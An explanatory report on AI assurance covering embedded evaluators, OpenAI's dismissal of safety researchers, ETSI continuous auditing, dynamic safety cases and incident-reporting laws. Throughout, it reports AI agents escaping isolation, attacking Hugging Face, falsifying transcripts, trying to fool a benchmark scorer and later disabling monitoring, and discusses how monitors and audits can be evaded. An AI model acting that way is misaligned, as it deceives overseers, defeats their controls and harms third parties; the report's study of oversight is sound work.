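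When embedded evaluators rotate out, they take with them the knowledge of internal systems that justified a permanent team. Rotation may also be impossible because so few people are qualified. Review by outside colleagues is easier to arrange, but it works only if the confidentiality terms let them see enough of the evidence. A reviewer who reads only the redacted report could catch weak reasoning but would not know if an embedded colleague had chosen to leave out a finding.

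### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The firings are now the main evidence for the worry that employees will be afraid to talk to evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said it had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, and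 that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that a manager told him verbally, without giving details, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

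The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected that the three had leaked information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal to talk to him. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. The outside researcher denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

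Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot establish who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute. But employees can see that OpenAI investigated contacts with an outside safety researcher and that METR's main contact at the company lost his job, so such fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account were entirely accurate.

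Clear rules about what employees may tell evaluators would help, and Korbak has called for them. OpenAI's list of approved employees provides some clarity, since people on it know they may talk. But the list also helps the company work out who could have told the assessors something. METR proposed private staff interviews on 14 October, and more than 200 researchers have signed an earlier public letter calling for protection from retaliation. Anthropic's general encouragement to share information should make conversations easier, although employees can't know how it would work until someone tells METR something that embarrasses the company.

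### Trade secrets that matter for safety

Developers worry that an embedded evaluator could take valuable methods to a competitor, even by accident. Reuters reports that they have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and banning people embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. Observers might protect secrets, but other employees would probably speak less freely in front of them.

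Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than working remotely. The developer can supply the computers, log what evaluators open and prevent them from taking copies, and it doesn't have to send credentials for sensitive systems over the internet. If evaluators had to wait before joining a competitor, they might even pose less risk than employees who can join one immediately.

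Such controls work less well when the secret itself is relevant to safety. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had warned about new model architectures that could make AI more capable but harder to understand or control. A model with such an architecture might do more of its reasoning internally, which would weaken any monitor that relies on written reasoning. Anthropic excludes architecture from what its employees should share with METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. METR can still test how much of a model's reasoning is readable, but without seeing the design, it may be unable to explain a drop in readability or predict whether the next model will be worse.

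A developer could let one or two evaluators under stronger restrictions examine such designs and publish only their conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence, as they already must for METR's findings on research speed.

### Whether there are claims to verify

Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views and not METR's, thinks much of the discussion about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies make few claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to do well on such tests.

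Apollo's four claims, published two months later, partly answer her. They are specific enough to guide an investigation, and they cover training, testing and internal use. But nobody has established how strong a red team must be before its failure to elicit subversion counts as support, or how often a monitor must recognise suspicious reasoning for that reasoning to count as detectable, so two competent teams could examine the same records and disagree about whether OpenAI had met the claims.

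Cotra therefore wants evaluators to spend less time checking companies' statements and more time producing new evidence, as scientists do. She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Other developers could then try the same safety methods on their own systems, and outside scientists could help set standards. Readers could also judge how well the evaluators had done their work, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly evaluator.

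By this standard, the amount of evidence Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators publish matters more than the number of evaluators they embed. METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, but neither right lets readers examine the redacted material. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that evaluators do not have time to publish everything.

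METR has also been cautious about what its involvement proves. After reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, METR said that its own practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. Its staff have tried to dispel the idea that METR officially oversees all the laboratories and would warn the public of anything really concerning. METR's access at Anthropic is now much better than in 2025, but Anthropic still has no legal duty to provide it.

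## Automated auditing and certificates that lapse

Six embedded evaluators cannot check every control at a developer every week. Software can repeat some checks that often and withdraw a favourable conclusion as soon as one fails. ETSI, one of three standards bodies that the European Union officially recognises, sets out a method for this in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them once they are on the market. ETSI offers its method as one way to do so, but the Act does not require this method. In *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, Fraunhofer FOKUS calls the ETSI document the first specification for tracking such requirements continuously and automatically, but the institute helped to write it.

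The idea comes from the auditing of companies. An annual auditor may look at a sample of payments months later, whereas software can compare every payment with a spending limit on the same day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 guide to continuous auditing by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. It also quotes Minkkinen and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that continuous methods can "keep pace with the AI system's evolution". An AI system's fairness and accuracy are harder to check than a spending limit because no log shows them directly, so much of ETSI's method concerns turning such requirements into something that software can count.

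### Who takes part

The method has three versions, which differ in who judges the results.

| Version | Who assesses the system | Who vouches for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | Usually the same outside body |
| Certification | An accredited certification body | The certification body, by issuing a certificate |

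In all three, the provider decides which rules apply, translates them into measures, runs the measuring software and supplies the evidence. An outside auditor must verify or formally accept the provider's choices. Before the automatic checks start, the people who will rely on them review and approve the measurement plan. They repeat this only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements, and ETSI does not define "significant".

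Many AI products include a model from another company. The product provider's software can query that supplier's assessment results and include them in the provider's own. This would help providers whose supplier quietly updates the model, if the supplier publishes its assessment status and keeps it current.

### One requirement from rule to result

A pharmacy chain might use AI to turn patients' voice messages into prescription requests, and want to know whether it works for older patients. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

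| Step in ETSI's method | In the example |
|---|---|
| Rules that apply | The system must be accurate for patients of every age |
| Quality dimensions | Accuracy, avoidance of unwanted bias |
| Risk | The system mishears an older patient and requests the wrong medicine |
| Requirement | At most 2% of requests from patients aged 75 or over name the wrong medicine; the chain checks this weekly and with every new version |
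| Metric | Share of sampled requests with the wrong medicine, in per cent |
| Measurement | Pharmacists listen to 1,000 random messages from this group and compare them with the system's requests |

ETSI requires the provider to justify the threshold based on the system's intended use, state how long it will keep the results, and identify the sources of uncertainty. If the measuring tool contains AI, the provider must also account for that tool's errors. This would apply if the chain replaced the pharmacists with a second model.

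The sample has to come from the named group. If patients over 75 leave 5 per cent of the messages, a sample of 1,000 from all patients would contain only about 50 of theirs, and at the maximum error rate the pharmacists would expect to find one mistake. An average over all patients would also hide a high error rate among older patients, since a system that is wrong for 6 per cent of them and 0.7 per cent of everyone else is wrong for just under 1 per cent overall.

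In the first week, the pharmacists find 14 errors in 1,000 messages, and the system passes. The chain then installs a new speech recogniser, which triggers an extra check. This time there are 31 errors, or 3.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.4 per cent, and the system loses its favourable status. The chain restores the old recogniser and has staff handle older patients' messages until another sample passes and the system regains its status.

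Systems with a true error rate close to the threshold are harder to judge. If the true rate is 2.5 per cent, the system will pass about 18 per cent of the weekly checks by luck. If it is 1.5 per cent, the system will fail about 8 per cent of them, or four a year, although it meets the threshold. The chain could require the whole interval to be below 2 per cent, which allows at most 11 errors, but a system with a true rate of 1.5 per cent would then pass less than a fifth of the time.

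ETSI asks providers to document uncertainty but lets them decide how it should affect the verdict. One compromise is to treat the first failure as a warning and immediately draw a second sample. A system with a true error rate of 1.5 per cent would fail both samples less than 1 per cent of the time, while one with a rate of 3 per cent would fail both more than 90 per cent of the time. The second sample briefly delays any change in status.

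### What happens when a measure fails

A system can be compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. When a result misses its threshold, the assessor must revoke or adjust the status, but ETSI gives no rule for choosing between the two.

One of ETSI's own examples is an imaginary model that forecasts demand for an online shop. Every day, software compares the live data with the training data and calculates a population stability index, a standard measure of how far the mix has shifted:

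index = Σ (live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

The sum covers all the categories in the data. If returning customers placed half the orders in the training data and now place three-quarters, the index is 0.27. ETSI's example also has an index of 0.27, above its threshold of 0.20. The report marks the system "non-conformant (temporary)" and gives the provider eight days to retrain it, but doesn't specify whether the shop should keep using the forecasts in the meantime.

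This check can detect a change in use that repeating a fixed test would miss. But it measures only whether the inputs have changed. The system could therefore lose its status after a harmless shift, and it would keep that status if a fault made its forecasts worse without changing the inputs.

For certification, ETSI envisages a "living certificate". The certification body's software would continuously read the provider's evidence and could renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the agreed rules correctly. A customer could then check the certificate's current status instead of relying on a SOC 2 report about a period that ended months ago. The certificate would still give little indication of how deeply anyone had examined the system, which the AI Assurance Levels are meant to convey.

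A system can keep running after its certificate lapses, so a change of status will have no effect unless customers and regulators have decided beforehand how to respond. They also need a rule for missing data. ETSI makes the provider responsible for maintaining the flow of evidence but doesn't specify a system's status when the evidence stops. If the old status remained, a provider that expected a bad result could keep its certificate by disconnecting the feed. Srivastava's rule that silence counts as unresolved would close this gap.

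### Safety cases that reopen

ETSI's method checks requirements one by one. A dynamic safety case goes further by connecting live measurements to a whole argument, so people can see which other conclusions a failure undermines.

The measurements are called safety performance indicators, a concept introduced by UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that each indicator belongs to a particular claim, which is violated when the indicator crosses its threshold. Some indicators, such as the rate of perception errors, update continuously. Others update after an event such as a major software release, or only occasionally, for example when experts judge whether the data are still representative.

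In the misuse safety case described at the start, the claim that expected harm stays below a threshold T depends partly on how long attackers need to get past the safeguards. An indicator could track the median time a red team takes to do this. If a new technique cut that time below the indicator's limit, the claim about the safeguards would fail, and the developer would have to reassess the conclusion about total harm. The separate claim that account bans slow attackers could still hold.

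*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* has the developer keep looking for such techniques after release. The red team, which can include members of the public who earn rewards for finding flaws, searches black markets and social media as real attackers would. The developer commits to acting before the estimated risk passes T, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. It therefore needs an earlier trigger:

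trigger = T − (expected rise in risk per week × weeks needed for a repair)

If, again for illustration, T is 100 units, the risk rises by 5 units a week and a repair takes four weeks, work has to start when the risk reaches 80. A new attack that spreads overnight could use up that 20-unit margin before anyone responds.

A breached indicator counts against a claim immediately, but a long run of good results usually increases confidence only when experts next review the case. *A Subjective Logic-based method* proposes updating confidence while the system runs. It uses subjective logic, which represents belief, disbelief and uncertainty as separate quantities and so distinguishes a claim with little evidence from one with strong evidence both for and against it.

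Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on an earlier proposal for dynamic safety-case management systems in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They propose software that adds new test and monitoring results to a safety case, a second tool that an outside body uses to check the case, and a registry of approved versions. They propose these because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so a safety case can't list every hazard at the outset. The indicators have the same limit, because nobody can attach one to a capability that nobody has thought of.

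Developers have published little about how they update safety cases in practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update safety cases after release as a question for further research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's statement that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" and calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

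Google DeepMind's published safety case, which argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, has a similar gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a three-month review by six outside reviewers, who wanted the safety case to include a justified period of validity and a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They considered this especially important because some of the abilities that would undermine the argument also make a model more useful, so the developer is trying to improve them. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research.

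### What a favourable status can hide

An automated audit can be no better than its measures, so somebody has to validate them first. In 2026 the Australian financial regulator APRA criticised banks, insurers and pension funds for relying on point-in-time methods for AI. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with the criticism but warns against concluding that one-off assessments are obsolete. Brown argues that an unverified system cannot show that another is reliable, so an independent person must at some point examine the measures, thresholds and software. Brown runs a company that sells such examinations, but ETSI's initial approval step supports the point. Brown also doubts that an organisation without the skills for a credible one-off evaluation could design the monitoring to replace it.

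Minkkinen and colleagues, whom Gomez and colleagues also cite on this point, warned of an "infinite regress" in which every audit tool needs another tool to audit it. In practice, the chain can end with something simple enough to check directly. Ordinary software tests can establish whether a scanner recognises email addresses, and people can test an AI grader on cases whose correct answers they know. But a grader's recall can change from one model to the next, so providers should treat a new model as a reason to revalidate the measures, even if the measuring software hasn't changed.

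Automation also favours what is easy to count. ETSI admits a source of requirements only if someone can derive metrics from it. That keeps the process clear, but it could exclude duties such as treating customers with respect, or reduce them to a poor proxy. ETSI's other worked example shows how a requirement can change when it is turned into a threshold. An assistant that summarises support tickets must not reveal any personal data in its answers or logs, but the threshold allows 0.5 per cent of entries to contain some, partly because the scanner raises false alarms. The assistant scores 0.3 per cent and passes. If the scanner raised no false alarms but found only half the leaks, the true rate would be 0.6 per cent and the assistant should have failed.

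Under ETSI's rules, the assessment excludes any risk that the provider has accepted. A system can therefore be compliant despite a serious known risk, so readers need the list of accepted risks as well as the compliance status.

A safety case can have the same weakness if its argument overlooks a route to harm. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both great stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers replied that people have caused enormous damage without deception or skill. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. An AI system could make a mistake of this kind while indicators of stealth and situational awareness stayed within their limits.

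The provider also controls the evidence, because even an outside auditor works from what the provider supplies. Leaving out a small part of it can change the result. In the pharmacy example, the chain might exclude noisy recordings, perhaps for innocent reasons. If these make up 8 per cent of older patients' messages and the system gets 10 per cent of them wrong, an error rate of 1.4 per cent on the remaining messages rises to 2.1 per cent when the noisy ones are included, which is above the limit.

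The auditor could detect the omission by comparing the number of messages in the sampling pool with the telephone company's count. METR made a similar check when it traced message-board posts at OpenAI. Encrypting the evidence or restricting who can alter it would not solve this problem, because the remaining records could all be genuine.

### Which controls suit automated auditing

Gomez and colleagues discuss these choices for internal audit, a department that checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board. Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to records and systems, so they could draw their own samples instead of accepting those another department selects. But they are still employees, so outsiders may doubt their independence.

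The main schedules they recommend depend on what the auditors are checking.

| What auditors check | Examples | Suitable schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical systems around the model | Access controls, logging, usage monitoring | Continuous where software can collect the evidence; annual for stable controls |
| The model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters for harmful answers | Every three or six months for the highest risks; continuous for some technical signals |
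| Governance | Board oversight, release approval, escalation of concerns | Annual |
| Unexpected problems | A new kind of jailbreak, a release without safety approval | A special review lasting six to eight weeks |

Continuous auditing can reveal a fault soon after it appears and spares staff from repeatedly assembling documents for auditors. But Gomez and colleagues consider it the least mature option. It requires expensive software and specialist skills, and it collects large amounts of sensitive data that the company must then protect.

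Automated auditing is hardest to apply where results go out of date fastest. Findings about a model can lapse as soon as attackers discover a new technique, but looking for such techniques requires scarce experts. Access controls change more slowly and are much easier to check automatically. A company could therefore have a lot of continuous evidence about its access controls but very little about what its newest model can do.

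A company needs both kinds of audit. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies and risk registers, but it had not repaired known software flaws, which attackers then exploited. A review of its documents could have missed these flaws, whereas an automatic check could have listed every unrepaired server. After OpenAI's alert of June 2026, software could have recorded how quickly staff responded, but a person would have had to judge whether they were right to let the run continue.

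## Incident reports, summaries and audits required by law

A company's monitors and auditors can find a fault without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI developers to pass on some of these findings. Developers may have to report particular events, send regular summaries of risk or, in Illinois, undergo a yearly outside audit. The public has learned very little through these laws so far. Almost everything it knows about the Hugging Face intrusion comes from accounts that OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face chose to publish.

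### State laws on a shared model

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Both the Illinois law and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

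| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Any developer of a frontier model | The same |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
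| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same |
| Outside audit | None | Every year |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2029, and redacted audit reports |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 for incident reports, January 2028 for audits |

Both laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

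- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

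A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or by evading its developer's control. Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened, and a near miss counts only if it involves deception.

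The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend it later but does not have to, so an authority could receive only an initial account and never learn the cause.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm, since a serious injury to one person is enough. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

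Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track such incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting. For example, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and must send updates until it is resolved. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code also requires suitably qualified outside evaluators to test the models.

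Separate duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, so this part of the Act cannot yet supply much evidence.

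### Whether the July intrusion was reportable

The Hugging Face intrusion is a useful test of these definitions because it is unusually well documented. Nobody is known to have been hurt. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed linked to cybersecurity benchmarks. That is far less than $1 billion of damage. Under the state laws, only the category for deception could plausibly apply, and it is debatable whether the intrusion meets each of its conditions.

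| Condition | Evidence that the agents met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts and tried to fool the benchmark's scorer | The known falsifications were small tests, and breaking out of a closed network is not deception in itself |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents took over an internal server and exchanged messages on it despite their intended isolation | OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see |
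| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, not whether it deceives OpenAI | OpenAI could argue that the test invited attacks on security controls |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company | The laws do not define "materially increased" |

Whether the exception for tests applies depends on what "this behavior" means. In a statement of 21 July, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI said it was testing the models on a benchmark of cyber capabilities, with their usual refusals reduced. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, as the grammar suggests, the exception does not apply, because the benchmark, ExploitGym, was not designed to elicit deception. If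 it means defeating security controls in general, the exception might cover most of what happened.

SB 53 probably did not require a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers this gap a mistake. He also wrote a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53.

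If the definition did apply, the deadline would depend on which discovery it was counted from. The Illinois law was not yet in force, so the dates only illustrate how a 72-hour limit would have worked.

| Discovery that starts the clock | Report due in California | Report due under a 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July: OpenAI finds that agents have controlled an internal server | 20 July | 8 July |
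| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |
| 15 or 16 August: METR learns of the falsified transcripts | 30 or 31 August | 18 or 19 August |

The earliest discovery matters most because a report on it could have reached officials before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the law had set a 72-hour limit and clearly defined the server takeover as a reportable incident, an official would have received the report three days before the attack. Under California's 15-day limit, the report would have arrived a week after the attack ended. The earlier report might have changed nothing, because agencies have to review reports but the reporting rules give them no power to stop a test. But someone outside OpenAI could have asked why it was resuming its cybersecurity evaluations.

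The date of discovery is disputed. In its technical report, OpenAI credits its own investigation with the discovery, but California said in a later lawsuit that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the incident only after Hugging Face informed it.

In the EU, the Code's five-day limit, counted from 20 July, would have required a report to the AI Office by 25 July if the breach was serious enough and the Act covers the models involved. The breach was probably serious enough, but the agents opened so little customer data that this isn't certain. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. But some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so OpenAI would have had difficulty relying on the exemption for the whole incident.

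A later case fits the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Routine internal use is not a test, so the exception would not apply. Whether OpenAI had to file an incident report would still depend on whether the agents had actually deceived it and how much the event increased catastrophic risk. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so the public has no right to know whether OpenAI filed one.

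### What the summaries and audits add

Incident reports provide no information about a company that has had no incident or has not noticed one. The three-monthly summaries are meant to fill part of that gap. They cover catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, from a developer's use of its own models, which is the part of the business that outsiders see least.

The wording gives the developer a lot of discretion. The developer must summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, and it can choose a different schedule if that is reasonable. It could not stop assessing this risk, because its published safety framework has to describe how it does so and it must follow that framework. But nobody outside the company checks the summary against the evidence. An official who reads four summaries a year will know what the company believes about its risks and can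 ask questions based on that, but will have little reason to be confident that the company is right.

The Illinois audit is much stronger. An outside auditor must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may pay the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The report must describe material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of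 SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

The auditor assesses only whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, which mostly means whether it wrote a framework, published it and followed it. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. For example, if a company promised in its framework to review monitoring alerts within a week and staff always did so in six days, the auditor would find full compliance. Yet the attack on Hugging Face took less than three days, so a similar attack could be over before staff reviewed the alerts.

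It is also unclear how closely the auditor would examine incident reporting, which a different section of the law covers. The framework has to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents, so the auditor would at least check that process. But the law requires more of any federal rules that could replace its own, which must include audits of incident reporting. A sensible auditor would test a sample of alerts to see whether any should have led to a report.

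Neither instrument amounts to continuous assurance by itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews, reviews after major changes, and automatic monitoring. The state laws partly provide the first two, but not automatic monitoring. Illinois requires an annual audit, and both states require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. But if a company replaces its monitoring system in April, an audit finding from March stays on its website until the next audit.

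Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to continuous assurance, because it requires providers to collect evidence throughout a system's lifetime and use it to judge whether the system still complies. But providers collect and judge the evidence themselves, so outsiders still need a way to check the result. Ideally, a law would combine Article 72's continuous evidence with the Illinois auditor's access.

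### What authorities have obtained

California's first public report under SB 53 is not due until 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. Officials have therefore pursued the July intrusion mainly through older legal powers. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company about its oversight and safeguards.

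California also issued subpoenas and, on 16 November, sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models in an environment it should have known was flawed. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The complaint's first page names the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This fits the view that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion, though the state may have had other reasons for not naming it there.

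According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents by the time of the lawsuit, so the public knew of about a third at most. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial.

California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and had published detailed technical and independent reports. Both accounts could be true, since a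 company can explain one incident thoroughly while saying little about others.

California used subpoenas to get a number that had not been disclosed voluntarily. But the subpoenas came after the harm, and the state is still arguing about the details. A duty to report each event within days would have given officials the same information gradually, while they could still act on it.

### Why incident counts mislead

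California's first annual report could accurately record no critical safety incidents, even though OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If none of those events injured anyone or met the conditions for deception, none would have been reportable. A count of zero would therefore be a poor measure of safety.

Narrow definitions are only one source of error. The number of reports that an authority receives is roughly

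reports = events × share discovered × share that meets the definition × share reported

A change in any of these factors changes the count. Suppose a developer has 100 reportable events in one year and discovers 20 per cent of them. The next year it fixes faults and has only 60 events, but better monitoring discovers 80 per cent. If it reports everything it finds, the count rises from 20 to 48 even though the number of events has fallen by 40 per cent. A newspaper could easily misreport this as the company becoming more dangerous.

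More incidents on the list since July could reflect worse behaviour, better detection or both. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, an agent in a training run escaped its closed environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stopped it. A comparable lapse in May might have gone unrecorded, because when staff saw forbidden internet access then, no effective response followed.

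The reporting deadlines also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company can avoid the deadline by not searching its logs. It might also argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event meets the definition. Illinois closes this second loophole by counting from when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. Neither law directly requires developers to search for unknown incidents, though a company that promises a search in its safety framework has to carry it out. Anthropic found its incidents from January and April only because it chose to search for them.

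Different companies may also miss similar incidents. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them, according to CyberScoop. If these monitors share a blind spot, several companies could report nothing for the same reason.

Organisations do not all count incidents in the same way. Anthropic described six runs as three incidents, one for each organisation affected, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute counted individual unauthorised actions. Unless the authority sets a rule for counting them, two developers with identical records could report very different totals.

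The state laws do not require a report to give the number of runs or hours of use over which an incident occurred, and nobody can calculate a rate without that number. Outsiders have the same problem with crash reports from most driverless car operators. Developers also don't have to say when they discovered the incident, but an official can estimate the date because California requires a report within 15 days of discovery. If a developer files on time and reports a January incident in August, detection took about six months or more. The anonymised annual totals may well omit this delay, although it would reveal more about a company's monitoring than the number of incidents does.

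### Making reports more useful

One obvious remedy is a wider definition. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would cover the stage at which the July agents escaped and weaken the incentive not to look for incidents. A developer could still comply using a very weak monitor, so the rule would also need a test of the monitor's recall.

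A wider definition of a reportable incident would bring in many minor events, and officials could struggle to find the important ones. They could ask for a full report of the serious cases and a table of the rest, showing when each event happened, when and how the company discovered it, and how many runs it had searched. Readers could then tell a rise in bad behaviour from a rise in detection much more often.

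Companies also need a reason to be candid. The Illinois law exempts incident reports from public records requests but gives developers no immunity for what the reports reveal. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the risk, because the state is using the company's own admission of more than 80 incidents against it. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that keeping fewer records is safer. The maximum penalty in Illinois for a first failure to report is $1 million, which may be less than a lawsuit would cost.

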